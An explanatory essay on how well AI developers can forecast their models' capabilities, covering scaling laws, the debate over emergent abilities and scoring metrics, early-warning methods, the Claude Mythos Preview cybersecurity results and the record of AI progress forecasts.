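Ganguli and colleagues compare a model's overall loss to a seasonal average and a single skill to the weather on one day. The average is easier to predict because it hardly depends on any one day. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that goes from guessing among 90 candidates, with a loss of 4.5 on those tokens, to adding perfectly lowers its average loss by only 0.000045. Nobody would notice such a small change on the loss curve.

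A developer may not know what a finished model can do either, because the model accepts any input and nobody can try them all. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues warn that developers and users may not know about most of a model's capabilities until someone happens to ask for them.

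### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes both a success and a failure of prediction. Shortly after the training run began, the company forecast the model's final loss on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted this formula to smaller models:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the computation used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation OpenAI used. The forecast was accurate even though the smaller models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

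OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. It assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) would shrink steadily as computation grew. Suppose that for one problem this quantity halves with every tenfold increase in computation. If a small model solves the problem in 1% of attempts, models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the computation will solve it in 10%, 32% and 56%. The success rate rises unevenly even though −log(pass rate) halves at each step.

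The company registered its forecasts before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method only works on problems that even the small models sometimes solve, because it extrapolates from their measured success rates. It therefore can't forecast skills that smaller models show no sign of, which are the ones that would surprise people most.

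The failure was on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which OpenAI mentions as an example of capabilities that remain hard to predict. The model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. For example, a man plays a game with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and he wins. He was still wrong to play, because on average he would lose $88. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, the worked examples in the prompt include only bets whose outcome matched the odds, so the model could get them all right by judging either the odds or the result. On the test question, the two rules give different answers.

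Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of sudden improvements and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They inferred that simply extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such an ability, which leaves open whether more complex methods could.

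In one case, developers misjudged what a skill would require. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested a design that reads text in both directions. Google's full-sized PaLM later beat chance without that change, though a version with 62 billion weights did not.

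Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed reported emergent abilities to the scoring. Over 92% of those reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the answer matches the reference answer exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability.

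If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the rest, it gets all L digits right with probability p to the power L. For a five-digit answer:

| Accuracy on each digit | All five digits right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

From the first row to the last, accuracy on each digit less than doubles, while the exact-match score rises about 25-fold. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the digits of a real sum aren't independent, but GPT-3's scores followed roughly this pattern. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement with model size looked smooth.

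A small test can also make a weak skill look absent. A model that gets each digit right a quarter of the time would get about one in 1,000 five-digit answers entirely right, so it would most likely score zero on a 200-question test. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote many more questions and found that even the smallest GPT-3 model they tested did better than chance at two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition.

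Multiple-choice scores have a different threshold. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% goes from no credit to full credit. Google's LaMDA models improved suddenly on some multiple-choice tests. The jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

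Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six tasks, they found that as small models got larger, they assigned more probability to the correct answers while their accuracy stayed flat. But they argued that this did not show at what size accuracy would start to rise.

The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for deciding whether a model has a capability. If the right total is 61,204, an answer of 11,204 has four of its five digits correct but is useless to an accountant. The smoother score is more useful for forecasting, because it shows progress that the all-or-nothing score misses. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore give developers a way to be less surprised, if they know in advance which skill to measure.

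### Jumps that remain

Better scoring doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at many points in training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of exams in Chinese. Performance stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain level, then improved. The pattern was the same for accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several continuous measures changing abruptly at the same time. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all.

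Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia. A larger model might raise the probability of "Canberra" from 5% to 20% and that of "Sydney" from 3% to 30%. It now gets the question wrong, even though it has learned something about the right answer. A developer therefore has to forecast both probabilities to forecast the score.

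Some of the unpredictability comes from chance. Developers seldom train more than one large model of each size, so they can't tell how much the result depends on the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous score.

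They found something similar when they replaced the last layer of an existing language model with random weights and retrained it, 80 times. Some copies with half a billion weights learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format, while others scored near zero. All the copies with 1.5 billion weights learned to do this.

If large models behave the same way, two companies using the same design and data could see a skill appear at different model sizes. Even a developer who understood the training process perfectly could then predict only the probability that a model would have the skill. Nobody has trained enough very large models to check.

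### Early signs of a skill

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for warnings in models that were still at chance. They fine-tuned partly trained models on examples of a task and found that this made the skill appear earlier, in weaker models. The more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They described the pattern with two formulas:

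score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k(log D)^α + C

L is the model's loss from its original training, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. E is the loss at which the skill starts to appear, B is the score before that point, and A sets how fast the score climbs afterwards. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to the results. To predict when the skill would appear without fine-tuning, they reduced D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

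On four standard tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. In some cases the researchers could make the prediction using models trained with a quarter of the computation the skill required. But larger models had already passed all four tests, so the researchers knew there was a skill to predict. A fourfold range is also short compared with the ten-thousandfold range of OpenAI's loss forecast. Still, the result suggests that quick learning can help forecast a skill. A model that learns a skill from a few hundred examples may not have it yet, but a somewhat better model probably will.

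A model's internal activity can also warn that a skill is about to appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied how models learn to continue a random sequence they have seen once before. This skill relies on a component that attends to the preceding token. After about a billion tokens of training, that component's activity was already about ten times its baseline, though the models could hardly do the task at all. By the next saved version, they could do it well. The activity was useful as a warning because researchers already knew the mechanism behind the skill, which they do for very few skills.

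Forecasting from loss alone has a weaker record. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published attempts to predict task performance from smaller models' loss. Simple trends fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the two models on the same set of known flaws. Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. They write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these capabilities,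 and they attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

The model's skill at exploiting software flaws was untaught only in the sense that Anthropic had not aimed its training at it. The company was deliberately improving the model's coding, and someone who gets better at understanding programs will usually get better at seeing how they can go wrong. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements help the model both repair flaws and exploit them. Their statement also leaves open how much writing about computer security was in the training data.

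Exact scoring probably enlarged the jump. An exploit either works or doesn't, and it usually takes several steps. If both models made 400 attempts and every exploit took ten steps, going from 2 successes to 181 would require the success rate on each step to rise from 59% to 92%, a large improvement in an existing skill.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports both kinds of score for a simulated 32-step attack on a network without active defenders. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16.

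The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index to measure how far Mythos Preview departed from the existing trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The tests mostly measure the ability to exploit known flaws.

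Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in discovering flaws. In May 2026, 21 organisations reported over three and a half times as many serious flaws as their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to partners who looked for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much effort. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl is heavily checked software, and its maintainers had already used other AI tools on it.

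Forecasters who extended the trend in AI cyber capability would have been right about its direction but underestimated its speed. The trend itself was hard to estimate. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, these rates would multiply task length by 2.8 and 5.9 respectively. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends.

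None of this shows how surprised Anthropic was. Its March statement described Opus 4.6 and was not a forecast for the next model. Carlini and colleagues use the word "emerged" to describe how the skill came about, and a company can expect a skill to emerge.

### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts that people wrote down beforehand are better evidence than recollections of surprise. At the end of 2024, a survey began asking people to predict AI progress over the following year, and 421 took part. Most of those with experience in AI were early in their careers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

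| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, although OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% soon after the survey opened. The largest miss was in cybersecurity, more than a year before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI read some forecasters' reasons and suggests that they neglected the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny, so part of the error was in predicting what companies would report, not what models would learn.

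Later forecasts were less accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by several groups. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

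Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most, but he still predicted only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. He gives two reasons for his early errors. He was unsure whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, when on the usual S-shaped curve it is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The second error is a mistake about scoring, much like the one Schaeffer and colleagues describe.

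AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those in September 2026, and Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Knowing how training works did not enable these researchers to predict what it would soon produce.

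Some forecasts overestimated the speed of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress month by month. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

Few of these forecasters were designing the models. The company leaders came closest, and they did comparatively well, but they can see unreleased models, so when they predict the next six months, they may partly be describing something their company already has. They also have a commercial reason to be optimistic, which would have helped their accuracy in a period when nearly everyone else guessed too low.

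### From surprise to ignorance

A surprise is an event to which someone had given a low probability. It can be measured as −log p, the same formula as a language model's loss, so an event given a 5% chance has a surprise of 3.0 if it happens. Even good forecasters should sometimes be surprised. If developers give each of 200 possible skills a 5% chance of appearing in their next model, and they are right about the odds, about ten of those skills will appear. Journalists will write about those ten, but to judge the developers' foresight we also need to know about the other 190. Ten surprises out of 200 is about what the developers predicted, while 60 would show that their forecasts were badly wrong.

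Memorable surprises are a biased sample, because a skill that arrives on schedule attracts little attention, and so does one that developers expected but that never came. The sample is also biased in the other direction, since nobody can be surprised by a skill that nobody has found. A developer who rarely tests a model could go for years without a surprise while knowing very little about the model.

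It also matters who was surprised, because a developer's staff may already know about a skill that surprises the public. The public learned in September 2023 that an OpenAI model could play chess, but an OpenAI employee had already said that GPT-4 could.

Developers who are surprised by a model's skill may not have known what was in its training data. When Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, demonstrated PaLM in 2022, he said it had never been trained on Bengali sentences alongside their English translations, but a later search of its training data found thousands. While checking GPT-4 for contamination, OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally been included in the model's training data. Such mistakes are evidence of poor record-keeping more than of any mystery about how models learn. They also undermine the claim that a skill was untaught, because developers can't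 reliably say so without knowing what was in the data.

Developers may instead know the data but misjudge how the model will generalise from it. In Hindsight Neglect, everyone could read the examples in the prompt, and they fitted both rules. To predict GPT-4's answer, OpenAI would have had to know which rule a larger model would follow. People usually mean this kind of ignorance when they say that developers don't understand their systems. The experiments with random seeds suggest that more study would remove only part of it.

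A late discovery about an unchanged model can also surprise people, as with chess and step-by-step prompting. Training had already produced the skill, but people lacked a suitable prompt. Such discoveries are a reason to search for skills more thoroughly before release, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone could have predicted the result of training.

Even a real failure of prediction doesn't prove a lack of understanding. Meteorologists understand the atmosphere well but can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next month. A successful prediction doesn't prove understanding either. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss by fitting a curve, without needing to explain why the curve has that shape. A surprise can show that the developers could not rule out a skill in advance, which is often what a regulator most needs to know.

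### What a fair test would record

A fair test of designers' foresight would use forecasts registered before training begins. OpenAI registered its HumanEval forecasts while GPT-4 was still training, and said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before later large runs began. Someone outside the company should choose most of the skills, since developers might otherwise pick those that improve smoothly with scale. The list should include skills that the developers expect the model to lack.

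For each skill, the developers would give a probability and define success precisely. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is an informal example. It covers five areas, including video and mathematics, and for each it names one task that it gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that it gave about a 20% chance. One of the easier tasks was to play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special fine-tuning. The forecast has to include conditions like the one on fine-tuning. For example, a prediction that GPT-J would be able to add could have been right or wrong depending on whether the prompt contained two solved sums.

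The definition of success should also not depend on the result. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* first defined the arrival of a skill as the point where a model reached half its own highest score. One unusually high score late in training spoiled that definition, and the paper had to use a fixed threshold instead.

The forecasts could then be graded by Brier score, where lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the skill appears and 0.64 if it doesn't, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The developers' average would mean little alone, because anyone can do well on easy questions. It should be compared with the average of outsiders who have only published test scores. The public trend was about seven months too slow for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had registered a forecast that was two months too slow, the five-month difference would measure what its staff knew and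 outsiders didn't.

The developers should also record what they know about the training data and which skills they plan to train. They could then use this record to look for the reason when a forecast fails. If the data turn out to contain thousands of unlisted examples of the skill, the developers were wrong about the data. If the prompt that revealed the skill also works on last year's model, that model already had the skill and the developers had failed to elicit it. If neither is true, they probably misjudged what the model would learn or were unlucky with the random seed.

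Developers can't list a skill that nobody has thought of, but they could forecast how many unlisted skills users will report in the first six months, using an agreed counting rule. If they expected five and users reported fifty, that would be much better evidence of poor foresight than one surprising example.
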